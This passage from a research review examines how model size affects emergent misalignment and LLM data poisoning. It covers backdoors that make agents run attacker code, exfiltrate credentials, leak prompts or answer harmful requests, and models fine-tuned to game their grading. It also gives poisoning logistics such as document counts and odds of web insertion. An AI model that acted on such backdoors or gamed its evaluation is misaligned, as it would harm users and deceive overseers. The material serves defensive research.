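The largest model in Bowen and colleagues' experiment has 72 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested GPT-4o and 12 openly released models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They studied emergent misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code rather than by examples in a prompt. All 5,400 training examples contained insecure code, so the experiment shows how far the effects of harmful training spread to other behavior, but not how few harmful examples are enough to cause them.

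Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed. The models completed 240 unfinished sentences unrelated to programming, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the results from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the difference in ratings between the two copies. This excludes any damage that harmless fine-tuning does by itself, which Bowen and colleagues' measure includes. They also chose the learning rate separately for each model, whereas Bowen and colleagues used one for all sizes.

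Only two of the 12 open models became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and they were among the largest. The effect was 3.1 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and 1.0 and 1.2 points for Qwen3-235B. Three others, including Llama 3.1 70B, became significantly more misaligned in one run. The remaining seven, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, did not in either run. Size and misalignment had a correlation of 0.67 (p = 0.012) across all the models, including GPT-4o, for which the researchers used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned on medical data instead, the correlation was 0.90.

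These results support the learning view, but a correlation across 13 models can depend heavily on a few of them. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is as large as the chat version, yet it showed the effect in only one run. The size ranking could also change depending on how parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all of them, and counting only those in use would make both models much smaller.

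Their data also suggest an explanation other than sample efficiency. Models that were better aligned before fine-tuning deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), and this held after the researchers controlled for size. Bowen and colleagues similarly suggested that safety training might be easier to undo in larger models. A model that starts out well-behaved also has more room to get worse, which affects any measure based on change in score. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

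Other studies of emergent misalignment have found conflicting effects of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Dickson and colleagues in which larger models were less misaligned, among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, though the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They also cite Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3 models on harmful medical data and found misalignment rates of about 42% with 32 billion parameters and 0% to 9% with 8 billion. The larger model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, so whether a size trend appears can depend on the training data. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that the full, mini and nano versions of a model all became sharply more harmful after such training, and suggests that susceptibility could depend on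 size.

Whether a difference between sizes appears may depend on how long the models are trained. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its 40 training steps and looked for the last copy without significant misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1 this was the copy from step 8, when the model had already learned at least 93% of the insecure coding skill. For Qwen3-235B it was step 12 in one run and step 24 in the other, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was step 28. The largest model's base version was again an exception, at step 36. If training had stopped at step 8, none of the models would have shown significant misalignment, and the results would have given no evidence that size mattered.

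## Does more clean training data protect larger models from poison?

More clean training data gives larger models little protection against simple backdoors. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This contradicts the view that clean data dilutes poison, but it doesn't show that larger models are easier to poison. In experiments in 2026, a more harmful backdoor needed far more than 250 documents, and clean data sometimes made an attack stronger.

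### The same 250 documents at every size

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. With eight combinations of model and dataset size, three poison counts and three random seeds, they trained 72 models in total.

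The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests becomes visible only after safety training has taught the model to refuse them.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is low for ordinary prose and very high for random text. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

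The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. If the attack required the same percentage of training tokens for both models, the largest would have needed about 5,400 documents.

The number of poisoned documents needed is "near-constant", in the words of the paper's title, so it could still vary somewhat with model size. The final results show only that it lies between 100 and 250, so the smallest model could have needed 240 documents and the largest 110, or the reverse. The training curves narrow the possible difference, because all the models had seen the same number of poisoned documents at any given fraction of training, and the backdoors took hold at similar points. The match was closest with 500 documents, where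 the ranges for all the models overlapped.

### Separating the poison count from the poisoning rate

In the main comparison, the larger models also had more clean text, so if size made models easier to poison, dilution could have hidden the effect. The versions with half and double the clean text help separate the two, because the amount of clean text varies fourfold while the number of parameters stays the same. The attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned documents.

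The researchers then tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They started with a copy of Pythia 6.9B, an openly released model, that its developers had saved halfway through training. They continued pretraining it for 300 steps with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate.

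They also poisoned copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. When they held the learning rate fixed, four batches of pure poison were enough for a strong backdoor in all three, and the fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect.

The way the poison was spread across batches mattered somewhat. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they filled half of a batch rather than a tenth. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch, so packing the poison into fewer batches gives the model fewer chances to learn from it. The researchers suspect a backdoor requires a certain number of these adjustments. This is unlikely to matter in practice, because an attacker on the web would rarely get many documents into the same batch.

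In fine-tuning, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they varied the amount of ordinary instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same for both harmful requests and language switching when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service.

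However, the Llama experiment's hundredfold variation in clean data was only in unrelated instructions. For every poisoned example, the researchers also added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so these contrasting examples increased along with the poison. Later work found that unrelated and contrasting data can have quite different effects.

### Does a constant count mean larger models are easier to poison?

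Bowen and colleagues found that larger models tend to learn more from the same poisoned fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues combine this finding with their own results and conclude that larger models trained on more data will be increasingly susceptible to backdoors. They state that this conclusion depends on extra clean data weakening the attack at least slightly.

A simple formula shows why. Suppose that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is

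k = c × D^a / N^b

where D is the amount of clean text, N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. The exponent a measures dilution. If it is 0, clean text has no effect, and if it is 1, doubling the clean text doubles the number of documents needed. The exponent b measures how much less poison a larger model needs when the clean text stays the same.

With 20 tokens per parameter, D and N grow together, so k is proportional to N^(a − b). A constant count therefore means that a and b are equal, but they can be equal in different ways:

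- **Both are 0.3.** A model with ten times as many parameters needs half as many poisoned documents if the dataset stays the same. A dataset ten times larger doubles the number again. Larger models really are more susceptible, and dilution hides it.
- **Both are 0.** Neither clean text nor size has any effect. Larger models are exactly as susceptible as smaller ones.

The evidence against dilution is also evidence against an effect of model size. The closer a is to zero, the less dilution could be hiding a greater susceptibility in larger models. The pretraining experiment is too coarse to estimate a precisely enough to settle the matter. If a were 0.3, four times as much clean text would raise the number of poisoned documents needed by about half, say from 130 to 200. Tests with 100 and 250 documents would miss this increase.

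The fine-tuning results are more informative because the clean data varied by a factor of 100. An exponent of 0.3 would have quadrupled the number of poisoned examples needed, which would probably have been noticeable. An exponent of 0.1 would have raised it by only 60%, which would be easier to miss. In that case, poisoning a model with ten times the parameters on the same dataset would take about 20% fewer poisoned documents, a real but small effect of size.

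*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) provides a more direct test in fine-tuning, holding the dataset constant and varying only the model. Creating a reliable backdoor took at least 23 poisoned examples in Qwen2.5 1.5B and no more than 15 in the 7B version, which corresponds to a b of about 0.3 or more. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, one dataset and one set of training settings. Bowen and colleagues' much broader experiment left the effect of size on backdoors uncertain.

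### When clean data weakens poison and when it strengthens it

Under the formula, clean data either dilutes poison or does nothing. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a third possibility. They instructed a version of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers, with a particular name in the prompts as a trigger. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. None of the lists contained German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German.

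When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, whose prompts contained other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still had no effect, so longer training doesn't explain the change. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time.

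A similar thing happened when the researchers fine-tuned the model on a more worrying behaviour, gaming the way its work was graded. All the training examples showed an assistant doing this under a system prompt that asked for it. When asked unrelated questions under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. With a dataset of the same size in which only 20% of the examples showed gaming and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

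Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small statistical model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger always appear together, so either could account for the hidden trait. Training favours the task, because it is the more prominent feature. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule that explanation out, which leaves the trigger. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the earlier formula, the share of the trait that the model shows in response to the trigger is

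L = 1 / (1 + v/P + v/(u + qM))

P and M are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The variable q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task (u) and to the trigger (v).

L is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone, using the researchers' illustrative values of u = 50 and v = 1,500. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%. Adding unrelated data leaves it at 3%.

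As the amount of similar clean data grows, the last term vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + v/P), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This could be one reason the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant in pretraining, which always includes plenty of ordinary text without the trigger. However, Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and they offer the formula as a simplified hypothesis. The formula also doesn't include the number of parameters, so it would predict that larger models are easier to poison only if v were smaller for them, which nobody has measured.

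Other results in the same study do show dilution. Replacing half of the clean lists with general instruction data reduced the rate of German answers from 34% to between 10% and 28%, depending on the source of the instruction responses. Adding clean lists also lowered the rate once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. When 250 poisoned documents are spread over thousands of pretraining batches, the average batch contains far less than one. The weak dilution effect that Souly and colleagues' argument depends on is therefore plausible in pretraining.

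Dilution should work better against poison that damages a model's general quality, because clean text then contradicts the poison directly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage followed a power law in the poisoning rate:

damage ≈ C × (poisoning rate)^s

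Both C and s were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage, but a higher s means the damage shrinks faster as the poisoning rate falls. Larger models could therefore be damaged more at high rates and less at low ones. The researchers deliberately used higher rates than backdoor studies do, so their results do not conflict with the finding that backdoors need a constant number of poisoned examples.

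### Harmful behaviours can need much more poison

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and did not put their main pretrained models through realistic safety training. They ask whether more complex behaviours would require more data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that could do serious damage. It made agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, download and run a program from the attacker's server.

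The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 short documents, were poisoned. All three sizes then went through clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the malicious command. The table gives the average over three training runs for the more effective of two poison designs.

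| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that occurs naturally in some users' requests | 13% | 52% | 93% |
| Rare text that the attacker has to insert | 2% | 4% | 11% |

This is the clearest evidence so far that size can increase vulnerability to poisoned pretraining data. The clean text and the poison were the same at every size, so neither can account for the trend. For the first trigger, the least affected 4-billion-parameter model (88%) was more vulnerable than the most affected 1.7-billion-parameter model (84%).

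The experiment doesn't show whether the larger models learned more from the poison or kept more of it through later training. Before fine-tuning, the models did not know the format of the test requests, so their success rates then are a poor measure of what they had learned. For the first trigger, the average success rate before fine-tuning was 8% with 0.6 billion parameters, 3% with 1.7 billion and 30% with 4 billion, but the three runs of the largest model ranged from 1% to 85%. The models also differed in more than size, since the smallest trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25.

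Hu and colleagues also tested constant counts, with about 20 to 25 tokens of training text per parameter. Each result is for the rare trigger and comes from a single training run.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the other trigger, 250 documents failed at all three sizes. The need for the backdoor to survive later training and the difficulty of the behaviour are more likely reasons than the documents' short length of around 200 tokens. At that length, 2,500 documents contain slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues' 250, and they still had almost no effect.

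In the row for 50,000 documents, success was much higher with 1.7 billion parameters than with 0.6 billion, but fell back almost to zero with 4 billion. This pattern fits neither a constant count nor a steady rise with model size. Each result comes from a single run, so the pattern could easily be chance. In the main experiment, success rates ranged from 4% to 20% across three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with this trigger.

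For a milder kind of harm, the amount of poison needed was closer to constant across model sizes. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poisoning rate, larger models saw more poison. A larger model can therefore be compared with a smaller one that saw a similar amount of poison at a higher rate. The last column shows how much more often the poisoned model preferred the favoured company than an unpoisoned model of the same size did, before any fine-tuning.

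| Parameters | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 0.60 million | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.52 million | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 150 million | 0.1% | 6.0 million | 20.1 |
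| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |

In each pair of rows, the larger model saw roughly ten times as much clean text and about the same amount of poison. In three of the four pairs, the results differ by less than two points. In the fourth, the smaller model was more affected, but it also saw slightly more poison. The amount of poison predicts the effect much better than the poisoning rate does, and the larger models show no sign of having learned more from it.

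*SilentCall* (2026) tests whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the fine-tuning data determines the success of a backdoor that makes an agent misuse its software tools. Across 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 examples made up 49% of the data. It became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share did not predict success. This supports Souly and colleagues' main claim for a different behaviour, although the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four and the study used one model size.

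The number of examples an attacker needs ranges from a couple of dozen to many thousands, depending on the behaviour, the trigger and the stage of training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports that more complex triggers take more examples to learn, and that the most complex usually failed even with 10,000. The figure of 250 examples for a backdoor that produces gibberish is therefore a poor guide to how many a more dangerous backdoor would need, even if the number for each backdoor hardly changes with the amount of clean data.

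It is also uncertain whether the constancy holds at larger scales. Souly and colleagues' largest dataset had 260 billion tokens. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than ten times the recommended amount for its size, or over 14 trillion tokens, which is more than 50 times as many. The pretraining experiments by Hu, Graf and their colleagues used smaller models than Souly's largest, so they do not reduce this gap.

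### Larger datasets and the limits of filtering

Souly and colleagues have another reason to think poisoning gets easier with scale. A larger training dataset includes more web pages, which gives an attacker more places to insert the same 250 documents. This argument would hold even if larger and smaller models learned equally well from each document.

The argument also concerns the size of the dataset rather than the number of parameters. A small model trained on 10 trillion tokens of web text is as exposed to poison as a large one trained on the same text. And a developer can enlarge a dataset without giving attackers more chances to insert poison, for instance by licensing books.

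Even on the open web, most of what an attacker posts will never reach a model. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on web pages by simulating each stage on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use:

1. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections.
2. When a page had one, the software that extracts its text kept an inserted comment 71.9% of the time.
3. Of the pages that reached the filters, 5.5% passed the checks for format, language and quality.

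Multiplying the three gives a probability of 0.13% that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data. To place 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which do not accept comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But their test comments averaged 38 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments probably would not have the same effect as 250 of those documents.

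If a backdoor takes the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is, developers have to filter larger datasets more thoroughly. Suppose that one web document in a million is poisoned, that documents average 1,000 tokens, and that a backdoor fails if no more than 100 poisoned documents get through. A dataset of 12 billion tokens would contain 12 poisoned documents, so the backdoor would fail even without filtering. A dataset of 260 billion tokens would contain 260, and a filter would have to catch about 62% of them. A dataset of 14 trillion tokens would contain 14,000, and the filter would have to catch more than 99%. If the backdoor depended on the proportion of poisoned documents instead, the same filter would protect all three datasets equally well.

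Filters catch some kinds of poison better than others. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. Souly and colleagues' main experiment used gibberish, so its backdoor might be among the easier ones to stop. The researchers also suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time to find additions. They did not test these measures.

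Checking documents one at a time would have missed the poison in Clarke and colleagues' number lists, because the lists contained nothing suspicious. A developer who tested the poisoned lists separately would also have approved them, because a model trained on them alone behaved normally. The backdoor would have appeared only after the developer mixed them with clean data. Hu and colleagues expect filtering to miss some poison and recommend also checking an agent's commands before they run.

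## Do backdoors survive later training better in larger models?

Researchers have not settled whether backdoors last longer in larger models. Souly and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues both cite a January 2024 study as finding that backdoors were more likely to persist through safety training in larger models. Souly and colleagues note that the study did not insert its backdoors during pretraining, and they consider the earlier findings as a whole inconclusive. In later experiments, larger models kept some backdoors better than smaller ones and lost others faster, but few of these experiments compared backdoors that were equally strong at the start.

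Bowen and colleagues suggest that backdoors may be easier to insert through data poisoning in larger models, and harder to detect and remove. They tested only insertion, and the effect of model size was uncertain for backdoors.

### Measuring what is left

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, define persistence as a ratio:

persistence = (attack success rate after further training) / (attack success rate before it)

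The further training uses no poisoned data. If a backdoor works on 80% of test inputs before this training and on 40% afterwards, its persistence is 50%.

The ratio can rank two models only if their backdoors start out equally strong. Suppose further training cuts the attack success rate from 99% to 60% in a large model and from 70% to 40% in a small one. The large model has the higher final rate and slightly higher persistence (61% against 57%), but its success rate fell by more percentage points (39 against 30). Its odds of success also fell much further, from 99 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1, which is a factor of 66 compared with 3.5 in the small model. The backdoor lasted better in the large model by the first two measures and in the small model by the other two, so the figures don't show which model retained it better overall.

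A real case shows that dividing by the starting rate doesn't correct for an unequal start. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports the effect of clean fine-tuning on a backdoor in FLAN-T5-large, a Google model with roughly 780 million parameters. On the film reviews used to plant the backdoor, the attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 65% or 59%, depending on the clean dataset, so persistence was about 60%. On three other sets of reviews, where the attack success rate started at around 35%, persistence was only 16% to 33%. The model was the same throughout, so its size cannot explain the difference.

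Even two backdoors that both start at a 100% success rate may not be equally strong. Suppose one fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs containing the trigger and another on 1 in a million. A test with 100 inputs will most likely show 100% for both. If clean training then raises the odds of failure a thousandfold in both models, the weaker backdoor drops to about 50% and the stronger one only to 99.9%. The stronger one would seem far more persistent, although training changed the odds by the same factor in both. Measuring the negative log-likelihood of the attacker's response before clean training would reveal the difference.

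### How a backdoor fades

Souly and colleagues tracked the decay of a backdoor during clean pretraining, but only in Pythia 6.9B. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and it was working almost every time by the point when they stopped adding poison. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed the poison into the training batches. One version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three mixtures, the researchers draw no conclusion about which kind of mixing makes a backdoor last.

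In a separate run, the researchers gave the model five batches containing only poisoned data near the end of its original training schedule, then trained it on clean text for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, the rate drops about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

Clean training also made the backdoor more selective. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor, but this soon became rare. A tester who doesn't know the exact trigger would then be less likely to find it by chance.

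Long enough fine-tuning on clean examples can remove a backdoor almost completely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on poisoned examples and then on clean ones. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

None of these tests varied model size, but they show that researchers comparing sizes must introduce the poison into each model in the same way. They also need to measure the backdoors at several points during clean training, because the ranking of two backdoors can reverse.

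### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, did vary size. They pretrained models with about 600 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. The researchers tested four attacks, each on its own set of models:

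- **Gibberish.** The trigger made the model produce nonsense. This still worked after the later training, on up to 100% of prompts. A clear effect remained even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poison.
- **Prompt theft.** The trigger made the model repeat the text in its prompt, which could include a company's confidential instructions. This attack also survived.
- **Biased beliefs.** The model favoured one product over another or got a fact wrong, without any trigger. The bias survived too.
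- **Harmful answers.** The trigger should have made the model comply with harmful requests. After the later training, poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones.

Only prompt theft became clearly more effective with size. In the smallest model, the trigger extracted slightly less text than a handwritten prompt could extract from a clean model of the same size. In the larger models, it extracted more. The other attacks showed no trend with size, and the researchers suggest this may be because the models had not trained for long enough. The smallest model was trained on about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest on only about 14.

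These results measure how much of each attack remained after safety training, but not how much the training removed. Most of the attacks have no success rate from before the later training, because the poisoned documents imitated chats and a base model does not yet behave like a chat assistant. Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if poisoned models still behaved measurably differently from clean ones. The larger models may have leaked more text because they had learned the backdoor better in pretraining, and the models may never have properly learned the backdoor for harmful answers.

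However, when the trigger for harmful answers was present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, while clean models did not. A backdoor that fails to do what the attacker intended can therefore still change the model's behavior.

The agent experiment by Hu and colleagues is also limited by the lack of a starting point. Final success rates rose steeply between 600 million and 4 billion parameters, but the backdoor's success rate hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests succeeded 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rare trigger succeeded 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% of the time at the same stages. The smaller models showed a similar pattern, so most of the difference between sizes must have existed by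 the end of supervised fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Alternatively, larger models may apply a backdoor more flexibly. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) compared models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters and found that backdoors in the larger ones worked with a wider range of prompts. In the largest model, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of the 12 prompt wordings that had not appeared in the poisoned data.

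This flexibility differs from persistence, but it could produce the same result. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents never used the finished agent's format, so the backdoor had to carry over to an unfamiliar format. A larger model might be better at this even if no model had forgotten the backdoor.

How the attacker wrote the poison mattered at least as much as model size. Hu and colleagues tested two poison designs. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the naturally occurring trigger had a success rate of 92.7% with one design and 3.2% with the other at the same poisoning rate.

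### Backdoors planted in fine-tuning

Persistence is easier to study in fine-tuned backdoors because researchers can usually measure them before and after clean training. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* found that clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor about as much in FLAN-T5-large as in FLAN-T5-small, which is roughly a tenth of the size.

Cui and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models refuse to answer when a film review contained the trigger. They first fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, then on maths and programming problems with some clean reviews mixed in. The table gives attack success rates for two backdoors. One was planted through poisoned examples and used a trigger selected by an algorithm, and the other was planted by editing the model's parameters directly.

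| Backdoor | Parameters | At the start | After clean reviews | After other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 0.5 billion | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Poisoned examples | 1.5 billion | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Edited parameters | 0.5 billion | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Edited parameters | 1.5 billion | 53% | 54% | 52% |

The backdoor from poisoned examples started at 100% in both models. After the clean reviews, the smaller model had kept nearly all of it and the larger one almost none, which is the opposite of the January 2024 finding. After the other tasks, the two models were about level, because the backdoor had fallen sharply in the smaller model and partly recovered in the larger one. The measured effect of model size therefore depended on when the backdoor was tested.

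The edited backdoor had almost the same final success rate in both models. Its final persistence was 98% in the larger model and 74% in the smaller one, which seems to support the January 2024 finding, but these figures differ because the backdoor started out stronger in the smaller model. Cui and colleagues also tested a simpler trigger, which started with a success rate of 100% in the smaller model and 46% in the larger. Training on clean reviews reduced these rates to 70% and 0%, but the unequal start again makes the comparison hard to interpret.

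The two models also differed in trigger length, which was 3 tokens in the smaller model and 10 in the larger one, so even the comparison with equal starts does not isolate the effect of size.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents based on Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Their backdoor made an agent send login credentials to an attacker when the trigger appeared in its task or in code it was reading. The clean training was 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful coding sessions, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing software problems.

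In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the session, and before the clean training the backdoor worked every time. A second test put the trigger at the earliest possible point. The table gives the attack success rates after each stage.

| Parameters | Main test, after fine-tuning | Main test, after reinforcement learning | Early trigger, after fine-tuning | Early trigger, after reinforcement learning |
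|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor at every model size, and reinforcement learning changed little. In the main test, the middle-sized model kept the most of the backdoor. With the early trigger, the backdoor's success rate rose with model size. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so a difference of one or two percentage points means very little, and the rise from 6% to 12% in the largest model is six more successes. Zhan and colleagues do not establish whether that rise would happen again. The success rate also fluctuated during fine-tuning, so stopping at another point might have changed how the models ranked.

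The largest model is hard to compare with the other two because it belongs to a newer generation and is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Inserting the backdoor also cut the share of software problems it could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, before the clean training began. The smaller models, which had solved none before, improved slightly when the backdoor was inserted.

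The models with 3 and 7 billion parameters are a fairer comparison because they come from the same series. The larger one kept more of the backdoor in the main test (20%, against 8% for the smaller), and the difference is probably too large to come from the choice of test inputs alone. This modestly supports the January 2024 finding, but it is only one pair of models. The pair that Cui and colleagues tested, from the same Qwen2.5 generation, showed the opposite after the first round of clean training.

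### Why clean training might leave a backdoor in place

Backdoors may persist because clean data without the trigger leave the training algorithm little to correct. In reinforcement learning, a model loses reward for a behaviour only if it shows that behaviour. Zhan and colleagues' agents never did so on 100 test inputs without the trigger, which may be why reinforcement learning left the backdoors almost untouched. They cite work by Boisvert and colleagues in which reinforcement learning also had hardly any effect on a backdoor. However, the agents' reinforcement learning lasted only 150 steps, compared with the 3,000 updates of fine-tuning, so the short training could also explain the result.

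The missing trigger cannot be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning without the trigger removed most of the backdoor in those same agents. Clean training may weaken a backdoor incidentally by adjusting the parameters that the backdoor shares with the model's ordinary behaviour.

Clean data can also train directly against the hidden behaviour, even if the data doesn't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with the German-language backdoor to answer in English when the user wrote in German. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. In Pythia 6.9B, which had learned it in continued pretraining, 2,000 examples reduced the rate almost to zero. These results don't show the effect of model size, because the two models differ in too many other ways.

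The same process may explain which of Zhang and colleagues' attacks survived. Only the backdoor for harmful answers stopped working, and safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Little in that training would stop a model from repeating its prompt or preferring one brand of printer.

None of this implies that backdoors should last longer in larger models. If clean data provide little training signal against a backdoor, that should be true at every size. For size to matter, larger models must also overwrite less of what they have learned. Studies of ordinary forgetting disagree on whether they do, and the finding that larger networks needed more fine-tuning to suppress a behaviour comes from experiments on very small networks trained on artificial symbols. For backdoors, Hu and colleagues propose reduced overwriting as a hypothesis but do not test it separately. It is also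 plausible that larger models lose backdoors sooner, because a model that learns more from each clean example may change more in response to it.

A direct test would plant equally strong backdoors in models of different sizes from one series, train them all on the same clean data and measure how quickly the backdoors weaken. The Pythia series would be suitable because its developers trained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same text in the same order. Researchers would still have to choose learning rates carefully, since a higher rate could remove a backdoor faster for reasons unrelated to model size.

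### Finding and removing backdoors

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, and a clean model scored 58.3%. After the later training, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger.

Souly and colleagues list five kinds of defence:

- **Inspecting inputs** for unusual text that could be a trigger. Ordinary data contain plenty of unusual text, so this produces false alarms.
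- **Reconstructing the trigger**, either by generating candidates or by working backwards from suspicious units in the network.
- **Altering inputs** so that the trigger no longer works. This may fail if the trigger depends on the meaning of a text and the alteration preserves that meaning.
- **Repairing the model** by fine-tuning it on clean data, removing suspicious units or distilling it into a new model.
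- **Inspecting the model** for internal patterns that distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

They warn that clean fine-tuning can be ineffective for large models. But they take this classification from the January 2024 study, so the warning may not be independent evidence that model size has an effect.

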